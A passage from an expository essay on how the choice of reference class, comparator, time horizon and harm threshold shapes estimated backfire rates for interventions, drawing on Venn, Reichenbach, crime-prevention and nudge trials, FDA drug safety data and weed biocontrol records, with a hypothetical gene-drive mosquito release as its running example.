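# Choosing a reference class for how often interventions backfire

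## What a backfire rate is and why it depends on a reference class

A backfire rate is the share of interventions of some kind that backfire, or do harm, meaning that they leave things worse than some stated alternative would have. An intervention is any deliberate action meant to improve an outcome, such as a welfare programme, a law, a new product or a line of research. People deciding whether to fund or run an intervention should need much more convincing if half of all attempts of that kind backfire than if one in a hundred does. Published rates for different kinds of intervention range from under one in a hundred to about one in two.

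Suppose a foundation proposes to release mosquitoes carrying a gene drive in a country where malaria is common, and that nobody has made such a release before. A gene drive is a stretch of engineered DNA that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of half, so it can spread through a wild population. The foundation wants the local mosquitoes to die out. How likely is the release to backfire?

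The proposed release is a malaria programme, and an analyst might find that 2 in 100 past malaria programmes backfired. It is also a deliberate release of a living thing to control a pest, a new biotechnology, and an attempt to change something permanently for every later generation. The backfire rates for those three classes might be 10, 5 and 40 in 100, respectively. These figures are invented, but all four could be correct at once, because each comes from counting a different set of past cases and the release belongs to every set. The foundation therefore has four rates instead of the one it wanted, and the highest is twenty times the lowest.

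A reference class is a set of past cases in which someone counts how often an outcome occurred, to apply the result to a new case. The frequency of the outcome within the class is the outcome's base rate.

### The four choices behind a rate

The class is only one of the things an analyst has to fix before there is a number at all. Write R(C, a, h, d) for the share of interventions in class C whose effect, measured against alternative a over horizon h, is worse than a harm of size d. To spell that out, take an intervention i, and let V(i, h) stand for how well things go up to time h with the intervention, and V(a, h) for how well they would have gone over the same time under the alternative. Then:

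R(C, a, h, d) = (number of interventions i in C for which V(i, h) − V(a, h) < −d) ÷ (number of interventions in C)

The class C determines which cases' successes and failures we use to estimate how likely the new case is to backfire. The alternative a, or comparator, is what we compare the intervention with. A clinic that does a little good is better than doing nothing, but worse than a better clinic that the same money could have bought. The horizon h determines how far into the future we count effects. The threshold d determines how bad a result must be to count as a backfire. At d = 0 every net loss counts, however slight, and at a very large d only disasters do.

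By definition, raising d can lower the rate or leave it unchanged, but never increase it. Switching the comparator from doing nothing to the best available option can raise the rate or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, since the best option is at least as good as doing nothing. Changing h can move the rate in either direction, because later benefits or harms can reverse an intervention's early results.

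That second pattern is called a reversal, a backfire in which the effect first looks good and later turns out bad. Malaria might fall for five years after the release, until a mosquito species that spreads the disease more efficiently moves into the empty habitat. An analyst who stops counting at year five records a success, while one who stops at year twenty records a backfire. Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still report very different rates for the same class because they stopped counting at different times.

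A funder can settle a, h and d largely by saying what it cares about. For example, it might care about harm relative to its next-best grant, over fifty years, ignoring anything small. But the choice of C depends on evidence about which past cases are a good guide to this one, not on the funder's priorities.

### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn illustrated this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866; rewritten for the third edition, 1888) by asking whether John Smith, a thirty-year-old man with cancer who lives in India, will live another year. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer.

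Venn contrasted this with ordinary logic. If nobody with this cancer lives for five years, Smith will not live another twenty, and other facts, such as that some residents of India live to fifty, add nothing to that conclusion and cannot conflict with it. With proportions, the three survival figures are consistent with one another, yet someone who hears only the first will expect Smith to live and someone who hears only the last will expect Smith to die. Examining Smith more closely doesn't help, because Smith belongs to all three classes and to indefinitely many more. Venn concluded that there are "no logical grounds of decision" between them, and that whatever settles the choice has to come from outside.

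Venn thought the problem was mild when the classes are nested. Smith, for example, is an animal, a man, and a man living in a particular district of India. Wide classes resemble him in too few respects, and narrow ones contain too few people to give a stable average. Venn therefore advised starting with a narrow class and widening it until further widening loses more in likeness than it gains in numbers. There is often a natural place to stop for people, but not for a house that might burn down. The class could be all buildings, only dwellings, only dwellings with a lot of wood in them, or only those with stoves, and in practice people use whichever statistics they can get. Interventions look much more like houses than like people in this respect, because they don't fall into natural classes such as species.

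The problem is worse when the classes overlap and neither contains the other. Venn imagined that nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, and that nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it. Both statistics apply to a consumptive Englishman, but they don't settle whether he should go, because both could be true whether nearly all consumptive English people died there or nearly all recovered. Venn admitted that anyone forced to choose would use the statistic for consumptives, but pointed out that this choice relies on knowledge about causes that neither statistic contains. Similarly, an analyst who thinks the mosquito release has more in common with other introduced species than with bed nets may well be right, but that is a claim about how the release works, and the resulting estimate of 10 in 100 is only as reliable as that claim.

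Venn's discussion of insurance contains a further point that matters for anyone who wants to publish backfire rates. An insurer could use either the English table or the consumptive table and come out even in the long run, provided that the mix of customers stayed the same. Once consumptive English people learned that consumptives paid less, they would all apply as consumptives, and both tables would go wrong. The reason is that the rate for a mixed class is a weighted average of the rates for its parts,

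R(C) = w₁R(C₁) + w₂R(C₂) + …

where each w is the share of the class that falls in that part. Change the shares and the average moves, even if every part behaves exactly as before. People who apply for grants have the same freedom as Venn's consumptives. A team that wants to release mosquitoes would much rather file its proposal under malaria control, at 2 in 100, than under species releases, at 10 in 100.

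### Reichenbach's rule and where it fails

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the reference class problem. His rule, which most later writers start from, is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, describes the rule as still widely held. The rule is appealing because, if cancer is relevant to survival, including people without cancer would give a misleading estimate for Smith, who has it.

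The rule gives little help when the narrowest class is nearly empty. Nobody has made a release like the foundation's, so the narrowest class has no history. Suppose the next wider class contains five past releases of engineered insects, all of which went fine. Reichenbach took observed frequencies as probabilities, which gives a backfire rate of zero. But if the true rate were 45%, five releases would all go well about one time in twenty. And if a sixth release went badly, the estimate would jump from zero to 17%. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, an analyst would need about 300 cases with no backfires. Applying the rule therefore depends mostly on what counts as "reliable", which depends on how small a risk the person deciding is worried about.

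In the 1930s, the American philosopher Ernest Nagel raised a related objection to Reichenbach's attempt to assign probabilities to scientific theories by counting. He asked which class a new theory belongs to, and how anyone could count the true theories in that class when, on Reichenbach's own account, nobody can know which ones are true. Reichenbach replied in 1938 that the first question was no more serious for theories than for any single event, and that in both cases one should use the narrowest class with adequate statistics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that advice doesn't help, because it gives no reason to include or exclude astrological theories from the class used to judge general relativity.

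Nagel's second question seems to be the bigger problem for backfire rates. Venn's insurers could count deaths, but to count backfires, someone has to estimate what would have happened under the alternative to each past intervention, which nobody observes. A class with hundreds of members can therefore still have poor statistics, because whether each intervention backfired is itself an estimate.

The rule also gives no answer when two narrow classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose 20 of 1,000 malaria programmes backfired, as did 10 of 100 releases of living things to control pests, and eight projects were both. All eight could have backfired, or none, without changing either total. Knowing both base rates therefore puts no limit on the rate in the overlap, which is the rate the foundation needs. Thorn reports that Reichenbach accepted this and held that the only course was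 to collect more data on the overlap. That is sound advice for a life insurer, but it is of little use to a foundation whose overlap contains eight cases, or one that has to decide this year.

Thorn argues that a person can often do better than wait, and derives a formula for combining the rates r₁ and r₂ of the two classes:

r₁r₂ ÷ (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

If 60% of the people on one side of a building own cars, and 40% of the people on its third floor do, the formula gives a resident who belongs to both groups a 50% chance of owning one, which seems fair because the evidence is evenly balanced. The results are stranger for rare outcomes. The formula combines the mosquito figures of 2% and 10% into about 0.2%, far below either. That would make sense if interventions in general backfired about half the time, so that both figures were evidence of a lower risk than usual, and if the two pieces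 of evidence were independent. Without some reason to believe both, the foundation shouldn't take much comfort from the result.

### Why calling it a degree of belief does not help

A natural reply is that the choice of reference class is a problem only for people who think probabilities are frequencies. Someone who gives the mosquito release a 10% chance of backfiring may only be reporting how strongly they expect it to backfire, and they can have that expectation without choosing a reference class.

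The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that most other interpretations of probability have a version of the same problem. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so it depends on how one divides up the cases. If the cases are "backfires" and "doesn't backfire", the probability of backfiring is one half, but if they are "helps", "does nothing" and "backfires", it is one third. On the logical interpretation, a probability is the degree to which some evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence is used. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, so it depends on whether one counts the set-up as the insects alone or the insects plus this river valley and its other mosquitoes.

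There are two versions of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. The permissive version requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. This avoids the reference class problem, but it lets one member of the foundation's board say 1% and another 90% without either making a mistake, and it is then unclear why anybody should act on either number. The stricter version also requires beliefs to fit the known frequencies, so the board still has to decide which frequencies to use.

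Choosing the reference class by using all the relevant evidence looks circular. A fact is relevant to the release if it changes the chance of a backfire, and that chance is what the board was trying to find out. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, grants that all the relevant evidence intuitively fixes the right class, but adds that it is unclear what counts as relevant without an appeal to probabilities. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), a reply to a paper by Fuller, comes to much the same view. It treats the choice between interpretations of probability as a distraction from the main difficulty, which is deciding which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief.

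Hájek thinks part of the problem goes away because every probability is conditional on something, so a backfire has no single, unconditional probability. (This is why R(C, a, h, d) includes C.) He concedes that we still have to choose which conditional probability to act on. Statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, they cannot solve it for an individual case like the foundation's.

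### Inside and outside views

Forecasters face the same choice when they decide how much to trust a plan. They can take the inside view and predict from the details of the project. Or they can take the outside view, also called reference class forecasting, where they set those details aside and look at how similar past projects turned out. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team that wants to know how long a school curriculum will take to write. The team can study its own plan or find out how long earlier teams took.

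Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that this inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic. The foundation therefore has good reason to want a base rate before it listens to its own experts on mosquitoes. But Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies only "if the reference class is properly chosen".

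There are five main views on how to choose a reference class for the release. One is to use evaluated policies and charitable programmes, because researchers have at least tried to estimate what would have happened without them. Another is to use technologies and research programmes, because a gene drive is more a technology than a charitable programme. A third is to use past attempts to shape the distant future, because the foundation intends the change to be permanent. Some people would use no class because they think no past case is similar enough, and others would combine several classes so that each influences the estimate.

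## Counting evaluated policies and charitable programmes

The main reason for counting evaluated policies and charitable programmes is that researchers have information about them that a collection of stories about good intentions gone wrong lacks. When a review gathers every trial of some kind of programme, an analyst can see how many programmes it covers and how many of them did harm. Each trial has a control group of similar people who did not get the programme, and their results show roughly what would have happened without it. The evaluators also measured something that could get worse as well as better.

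Harm is easy to miss without a control group, as the criminologist Joan McCord argued in *Cures That Harm* (2003). She had followed up the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a delinquency prevention programme that left its participants worse off. Her paper described five types of crime prevention programme that seemed promising but did harm. Participants' gratitude is a poor guide, because people can appreciate a programme that harms them. Measuring a single outcome isn't enough either, since a programme might reduce crime but increase mental illness or heavy drinking. McCord also warned that journal editors may reject harmful findings because they see no constructive value in them. She wrote that choosing between social programmes would remain "a dangerous guess" until evaluators tested them for safety as well as efficacy.

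These five types of programme can't be used to estimate how often programmes backfire, though, because McCord picked them for being harmful. She could have drawn them from ten types or from a thousand.

### Crime prevention programmes

*When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) provides the missing denominator, the number of interventions evaluated. Welsh and Rocque started with 34 systematic reviews on crime and justice from the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that reviews social programme research. A systematic review is based on a search for every study that meets stated criteria, including unpublished ones. They excluded ten reviews that dealt with places, such as city centres, instead of people, and nine more for other reasons, such as having no crime outcomes.

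The remaining 15 reviews covered 574 studies, each of one programme, and gave 645 effect sizes, which are standardised estimates of how much difference a programme made. Of these, 232 were desirable and 391 were null results, meaning researchers could not distinguish them from no effect. The other 22, or 3.4%, were harmful. Each came from a different study, so 3.8% of the studies, or about one in 26, found a harmful effect.

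A result counted as harmful only if people in the programme did significantly worse than the control group on a measure of crime or delinquency. "Significantly" means by more than chance would usually produce if the programme made no difference. Welsh and Rocque used the latest follow-up when a study had more than one, so they left out a programme for disruptive boys in Montreal. Three years after it ended, mothers of boys in the programme reported more delinquency than mothers in the control group, but much later follow-ups showed no harm.

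These rules determine the comparator, horizon and threshold behind the 3.8% figure. The comparator is whatever the control group received, which was sometimes ordinary probation or prison. The horizon is the last follow-up, and evaluators of crime prevention often stop after 6 or 12 months. The threshold varies with the size of harm each study was large enough to detect. One of the studies that found harm had 32 participants and could detect only a very large harm, while another had 8,399 and could detect a fairly small one.

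The true rate of harm could be higher or lower than 3.8%, because small studies miss some real harms and significance tests produce some false positives. At the usual 5% level, a programme that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful. About 400 of the 645 effects showed no benefit. If all of those programmes did nothing, about ten would still have looked harmful by chance, so chance could account for a good part of the 22 harmful results. Welsh and Rocque accept that they can't rule this out for types of programme with only a few harmful results.

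Only three of the 22 harmful results came from randomised experiments, in which chance decides who gets the programme. In the other 19 studies, the groups being compared may have differed from the start, which may explain some of the apparent harm. Welsh and Rocque think measurement problems are an unlikely explanation, because every study had to meet the quality standards of the original reviews. That is some reassurance, but meeting those standards doesn't make groups comparable as reliably as randomisation does.

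An increase in crime also doesn't show that a programme did harm overall. Ten of the 22 studies reported positive or null effects on other outcomes, and Welsh and Rocque warn against treating one bad effect as proof that a programme is harmful. Conversely, a programme that reduced reoffending but damaged its participants' health would appear in this count as a success.

An analyst who estimated the backfire rate from published work alone would have found only seven of the 22 harmful studies. The other 15 were dissertations or unpublished government reports.

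### Different rates inside the same dataset

The 3.8% figure is an average over programmes with very different records. The table gives the share of studies with a harmful result for each type of programme that Welsh and Rocque counted.

| Type of programme | Studies | Harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight (prison visits meant to frighten young people out of crime) | 7 | 2 | 29% |
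| Second responder (follow-up visits after reports of family violence) | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Boot camps | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| Court-mandated treatment for domestic violence | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Custodial compared with non-custodial sentences | 23 | 2 | 9% |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 4 | 7% |
| Drug courts (supervised treatment for offenders who use drugs) | 154 | 5 | 3% |
| Anti-bullying programmes in schools | 53 | 1 | 2% |
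| Seven other types | 230 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 574 | 22 | 3.8% |

The seven types with no harmful results were cognitive-behavioural therapy for offenders, drug substitution, early parent training, mentoring, self-control training, programmes for serious juvenile offenders and non-custodial employment programmes.

A city council thinking about a Scared Straight programme could therefore quote a backfire rate of 29%, from seven studies, or 3.8%, from 574. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't help much, because seven studies are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 71%. Rates of zero are no more reliable. None of the eight studies of employment programmes found harm, but that would happen about one time in twenty even if the true rate were 31%.

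Still, the differences between types don't look like pure noise. If boot camps had a true rate of 3.8%, five or more harmful results among 32 studies would occur less than one time in a hundred. So a council shouldn't ignore the narrow rate, though it might reasonably move it some way towards the wider average, an adjustment statisticians call partial pooling.

The 29% figure understates the evidence that Scared Straight backfires, because it counts only the two studies out of seven that detected harm on their own. In the other five, the young people who had visited a prison also did worse than the control group, though not by enough to rule out chance. When Petrosino and colleagues combined all seven studies in an earlier review, they found that the programme did harm overall. That combined result best answers the council's question of whether Scared Straight backfires.

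Whether a programme looks harmful depends partly on what it is compared with. In some studies of juvenile boot camps, the control group received drug counselling and basic education while the boot camp group spent more of its time on physical training. Some of those camps may have looked harmful because the control group's programme was good.

The reason a programme did harm also matters, because it affects whether the next one will. Welsh and Rocque attribute the Scared Straight results to a bad idea that better-run visits could not have fixed. They think the five harmful drug courts were probably badly run, since drug courts reduced reoffending by 12% on average, although the original studies gave too little detail to be sure. A team that opens another drug court can use the 3% figure and concentrate on running the court well, but a team with an untested idea doesn't know which row of the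 table applies to it.

McCord suspected a more specific cause, that delinquent young people who spend time together in a programme teach one another delinquent behaviour and encourage it. Criminologists call this deviancy training. If she was right, "programmes that bring delinquents together" might be a better class than any in the table. Of the 19 harmful programmes that worked either only in groups or only one to one, 14 used groups, including all four programmes for juveniles. But Welsh and Rocque coded this feature only for the harmful studies, so we don't know how many harmless programmes also used groups and can't calculate a backfire rate for group programmes. Many successful youth programmes also use groups.

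### Nudges by government agencies

The Campbell reviewers searched for unpublished studies but could not be sure of finding them all. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) had a complete record for *RCTs to Scale*, because two American nudge units gave them the results of every trial since 2015. One unit works with federal agencies, and the other worked mainly with cities. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by making a letter about an unpaid bill clearer, but leaves people's options and financial incentives largely unchanged.

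After dropping trials they couldn't compare with the rest, DellaVigna and Linos had 126 randomised trials of 241 nudges, involving more than 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. In academic journal trials that met the same criteria, the average gain across 74 nudges was 8.7 points.

They estimate that trials with a significant result were ten times as likely to be published as trials without one, and that this explains about 60 to 70% of the gap. Most of the rest reflects differences between the nudges. For example, researchers whose trials appeared in journals more often approached people in person, while the agencies mostly sent emails, letters and postcards.

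DellaVigna and Linos report in the paper's supplement that 46 of the units' 241 nudges, or 19%, moved the outcome in the wrong direction. Thirteen nudges, or 5.4% of the total, did so significantly. In the journals, 6 of 74 nudges had negative results and none was significant, so an analyst who had seen only the journals would have put the rate of significant harm at zero.

Selective publication probably isn't the whole reason for that zero. The median nudge in the journals reached 484 people, compared with 10,006 for the nudge units, so the academic trials could rarely have detected a small harm. The 13 harmful results in the units' records are also more than chance would be expected to produce. If all 241 nudges had done nothing, about six would have looked significantly harmful. (Nudges in the same trial often shared a control group, which makes this comparison rougher than it looks.)

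The harms were mostly slight. One of the worst results came from a redesigned web page that was meant to encourage people to apply for a seat on a city board but had the opposite effect. The city could go back to the old page. Whether 5.4% is a worrying rate depends a lot on whether a result like this counts as a backfire.

The 5.4% for nudges and the 3.8% for crime prevention also don't establish that policies backfire about one time in twenty. The nudge trials measured outcomes about 60 days after the nudge on average, while the crime studies usually measured them much later. The nudge trials were also mostly larger, so they could detect smaller harms. With such different time horizons and detection thresholds, the two figures could easily be close by chance.

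Even the complete record covers only the nudges that agencies tested, which differ from the ones they use. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos found in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2022) that city departments adopted the nudge after only 27% of 73 trials. If the departments mostly dropped the nudges that did badly, the nudges now in use backfire less than 5.4% of the time. If they chose for other reasons, the rate might be about the same.

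### Schools, aid programmes and laws

Education has many trials, but getting a backfire rate from them is hard. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 randomised trials with 1.2 million pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation in England and a US government centre commissioned the trials, and both require publication whatever the result. The programmes raised attainment by a small amount, 0.06 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how spread out pupils' scores are. About two thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average.) Ninety-one trials had an effect above zero, and the other 50 (35%) had an effect of zero or below.

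That 35% isn't a backfire rate, because the trials had wide margins of error. If every programme had truly raised scores by 0.06, about one trial in five would still have come out negative by chance. Some of the 50 programmes with negative results may well have done harm, but the count alone doesn't show how many.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also assessed how informative each trial was, using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The data supported a benefit in 23% of trials, supported no effect in 38%, and did not clearly favour either in 40%. These were the only two hypotheses compared, so a programme that lowered scores would have been counted among the 38% or the 40%. The design was sensible for finding out whether schools can learn what works from trials, but it leaves out the possibility of harm, which is the gap McCord complained about.

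The Education Endowment Foundation's *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, a reply to the paper, objects that the analysis covers only the headline attainment result of each trial. That result could miss harm, for example if a reading programme raised reading scores but took time away from mathematics. More recent trials are unlikely to settle the matter, since Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, extended the data on the English trials to 2025 and found no appreciable improvement in precision.

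*The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) reports that 36% of effects in randomised education trials with standardised tests are below 0.05 standard deviations. A funder can conclude from this that many programmes achieve little. But the 36% includes programmes that helped slightly along with any that did harm, so a funder would be badly misled if they treated it as a backfire rate, as people sometimes do with failure rates.

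None of these counts covers charitable programmes in poor countries. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has examined the size of education programmes' effects in low- and middle-income countries, and whether the usual labels of "small" and "large" suit those effects. Estimating a backfire rate would instead require counting the programmes whose participants ended up worse off than the control group. Applying the 3.8% figure to a charity that runs village schools would mean assuming, for no obvious reason, that village schools backfire about as often as a mixture of boot camps, drug courts and anti-bullying lessons.

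Laws are even harder to evaluate, because a law usually applies to everyone in a place, which leaves no control group there. Researchers can compare places with and without the law, or the same place before and after. Police1, a trade publication for police officers, describes a review of juvenile curfews which found that, on average, they slightly increased juvenile crime during curfew hours and had close to no effect on crime over the whole day. This suggests that curfews don't reduce crime as mayors hope. But an average effect for one kind of law doesn't show what share of curfews backfired, let alone what share of laws do.

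### Whether the measured rates apply more widely

Most policies and charities are never evaluated, and these rates may not hold for them. Suppose researchers have evaluated one programme in ten and 4% of those did harm. The rate for all programmes could be as low as 0.4%, if none of the others did harm, or as high as 90.4%, if all of them did. The trials alone don't rule out either extreme, though both are implausible.

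It isn't clear whether evaluated programmes are more or less likely to backfire than others. Organisations that agree to a trial may be more careful than average, or more confident in what they do. But researchers might choose to test programmes they already doubt. Sims and colleagues note that education experiments rarely use representative samples, probably because many of the schools researchers approach don't agree to take part. The same programme can have quite different effects in different schools, so a good result among volunteers may not hold elsewhere.

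Welsh and Rocque point out that researchers monitoring an experiment can stop it if the people in the programme start doing worse than the control group. Harms in trials may therefore be smaller than harms from similar programmes that run for years without monitoring.

A nudge unit can stop sending a letter, and a city can close a boot camp, but the foundation in the previous section couldn't call back its gene-drive mosquitoes once it released them. If they spread into the villages it had set aside for comparison, it would also lose its control group.

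Trials also measure few outcomes, and often narrow ones. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), an analysis of 123 randomised nudge trials, found smaller effects where researchers had defined the outcome more broadly, and attributed this to substitution. For example, a reminder might bring more people to one vaccination clinic partly by drawing them away from another, and a trial that counted only visits to the first clinic would overstate the gain. Some of the small gains in the nudge units' records might disappear on a broader measure, and a few might turn out to be losses if the nudges also had costs.

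Comparing individuals can also hide effects on everyone else. Suppose a letter helps unemployed people apply for jobs sooner, and they get jobs that people in the control group would otherwise have had. The trial would record a benefit even if total employment stayed the same. Economists call these general-equilibrium effects, and DellaVigna and Linos say their comparison did not involve them. Such effects hardly matter for a redesigned bill, but they could be the most important effects of a policy meant to change a whole labour market or ecosystem.

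Defenders of this class can answer that every other class has the same problems and worse ones. If nobody measured the outcomes, an analyst has to rely on the cases people remember, and people remember disasters. Before Welsh and Rocque, for example, the literature on harmful crime prevention consisted largely of reviews of programmes already known to have done harm. One covered five programmes, and another covered 17 studies of alcohol and drug prevention. Neither review could show whether harm was common.

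The two best-known harmful programmes, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study and the Adolescent Transitions Program, aren't among the 22 because none of the 15 reviews included them. Welsh and Rocque were right not to add them, since doing so without also adding the successes that the reviews missed would have inflated the rate.

This is a strong reason to prefer 3.8% to an impression of how often good intentions go wrong, but a weaker reason to apply it to every intervention. A control group makes the rate more likely to be right for the programmes counted, but a new programme may not resemble them. Reminder letters and drug courts do closely resemble them, so a funder would need a good reason to start from any other class. The mosquito release resembles them only in its ordinary parts, such as the letters asking villagers to attend a public meeting. None of the trials or studies in these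 counts involved releasing anything that could breed, so they provide almost no evidence about how often such releases go wrong.

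## Counting technologies and research programmes

People who prefer to count technologies argue that trials of programmes miss the ways interventions do the most damage. A successful technology spreads to millions of people who never took part in any test. By the time someone finds a problem, companies have built factories around the technology and customers rely on it. The harm may also come about in a way nobody thought to check.

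Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did harm that a trial comparing households would have missed. Manufacturers began using these gases in refrigerators around 1930, because the refrigerants of the time could poison people or catch fire and CFCs did neither. A trial that gave CFC refrigerators to some households and older models to others would have found a clear benefit. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which shields everyone from ultraviolet light, so both groups would have suffered equally.

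The proposed gene-drive mosquitoes would also spread widely and be hard to withdraw, so technologies look like a better reference class for them than drug courts. But we can calculate a rate only if somebody has counted the harmless technologies along with the harmful ones. Researchers have done that for new medicines, which companies can't sell without a regulator's approval, and for the insects and fungi that governments release to control weeds.

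### New drugs

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Three drugs (1.4%) left the market for safety reasons, but 71 (32%) had a "safety event", which could be a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent warning on a US drug label) or an FDA safety communication (a public notice about a risk).

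A safety event means the regulator identified a new risk after approval, not that patients would have done better without the drug, so the 32% isn't a backfire rate. Suppose a drug saves 20 of every 1,000 people who take it and causes fatal liver failure in one. The FDA would probably add a boxed warning once it learned of the liver failures, but the drug would still save far more people than it killed. The warning might improve the balance if doctors stopped giving the drug to people with weak livers.

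A drug can also do net harm without any safety event. If a new pill replaces an older one that worked slightly better, patients do worse, but no single bad outcome looks like a side effect, so the regulator has nothing to warn about. Downing said in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) that the analysis could not show whether the "right number" of safety events was being found.

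The percentage also depends heavily on which regulatory actions count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, or 69%, compared with 32% in the study by Downing and colleagues. Most of the 36 had only a new entry in the ordinary "warnings and precautions" part of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Six had new boxed warnings, four had safety communications and two left the market for safety reasons, so at most 12 of the 52, or 23%, had an event of the kind counted in the earlier study. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that leaves out safety communications and gives a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal over 25 years.

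Withdrawals for safety are a closer match to backfires, because they usually mean that someone judged the risks to outweigh the benefits. But there are only three cases, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 4%.

A drug's removal also doesn't always mean that it did harm. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) identified 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 of them, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88, often for commercial reasons and sometimes partly for safety. The maker of doxylamine, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, discontinued it after lawsuits over suspected birth defects. Bendectin, the brand at the centre of those lawsuits, also appears on a list of alleged false alarms discussed below. If the suspicion was wrong, the harm came from removing the drug. Bindel and Seifert also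 point out that a drug's popularity affects its chance of removal, because a rare side effect is more likely to be noticed when more people take the drug.

Judging by the drug record, about one approved drug in a hundred leaves the market for safety reasons. That rate is weak evidence about drugs that are slightly worse than the alternative.

### Insects and fungi released against weeds

The other register covers weed biological control, which is closer to the mosquito release. When an imported plant becomes a serious weed, governments sometimes import an insect or fungus, called the "agent", that attacks it in its native range. Once an agent is established, it breeds and spreads without further help, and nobody can withdraw it. The main danger is that it will also attack plants that people want to keep.

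Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, searched for records of non-target damage from 512 weed biocontrol agents released up to May 2012. They graded the damage on a five-step scale adapted from one that New Zealand's regulator used. The table shows the worst recorded damage for each agent.

| Worst damage | Meaning | Agents | Share |
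|---|---|---|---|
| None known | | 469 | 91.6% |
| Minimal | Occasional feeding, little successful breeding on the plant | 33 | 6.4% |
| Minor | Feeding damage from which plants recover | 6 | 1.2% |
| Moderate | Agent maintains a population on the plant and affects its reproduction | 2 | 0.4% |
| Major | Plants die, with an easily detectable effect on their numbers | 1 | 0.2% |
| Massive | Plants die before reproducing, and their numbers fall rapidly | 1 | 0.2% |

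Suckling and Sforza count damage as significant if it is "moderate" or worse, because that is when the plant's population starts to suffer. By that standard, 0.8% of agents did significant damage. The figure is 8.4% if any feeding on a non-target plant counts.

The worst case is the cactus moth, which is famous for clearing prickly pear from Australia. In 1957 it was released in the Caribbean, where people regarded some native cacti as weeds. It then spread to Florida, either on its own or on nursery plants, and now threatens a critically endangered cactus. The "major" case is a weevil released in North America in 1969 to eat imported thistles. It also attacks native thistles, but researchers had tested it on only one of them because the rules did not then require more. Both outcomes were foreseeable, and Suckling and Sforza say that regulators would not permit either release today. Officials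 then cared much more about crops and grazing land than about wild thistles, so part of what has changed since is what counts as harm.

The 8.4% is probably too low, because in most places nobody checked afterwards. In New Zealand, where researchers did check, a field survey of 33 agents found that eight (24%) attacked non-target plants. Five of the eight attacked native species, but the damage to those was minimal or minor. This fits the view that people overlook slight damage much more often than the collapse of a plant population. But the sample is too small to be strong evidence that serious damage is rare. Even if 9% of agents did serious damage, a sample of 33 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

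*How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) added unpublished reports and personal communications from researchers to the published record. It found that 60 of 457 agents (13.1%) had attacked non-target plants. Eighteen (3.9%) could live on such a plant indefinitely, even without the weed. Hinz and her co-authors thought that only two of these eighteen (0.4% of all agents) could reduce a non-target plant's population, and they discussed the cactus moth's spread to Florida separately. Both reviews therefore include between two and four serious cases, but they differ a good deal on slight damage.

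None of these figures measures whether a release did more harm than good. About 24% of the agents in New Zealand clearly suppressed the weed they were meant to control, and such a release could be a great success even if the insects also fed on a garden shrub. About 36% never established, and presumably did little harm or good apart from the wasted money.

The figures also leave out the kind of harm that matters most for the mosquito release. There is little risk that the foundation's mosquitoes will eat the wrong plant; the main concern is what happens when the mosquitoes disappear. Suckling and Sforza looked for such indirect effects and found only four cases, two of which they considered hypothetical, because so few people had studied the question. In one of the better-supported cases, beetles cleared St John's wort and other weeds became worse. Similarly, a more efficient malaria mosquito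 might move into the empty habitat, and nobody knows how common such replacements are.

### Technologies as a whole

Drugs and weed agents are small and unusual parts of technology. People who argue that technologies often backfire more commonly mention CFCs and leaded petrol. Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and exhaust fumes then spread lead, which damages children's brains, through the world's cities. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison, whereas the mechanism by which CFCs damage ozone was unknown when they were introduced.

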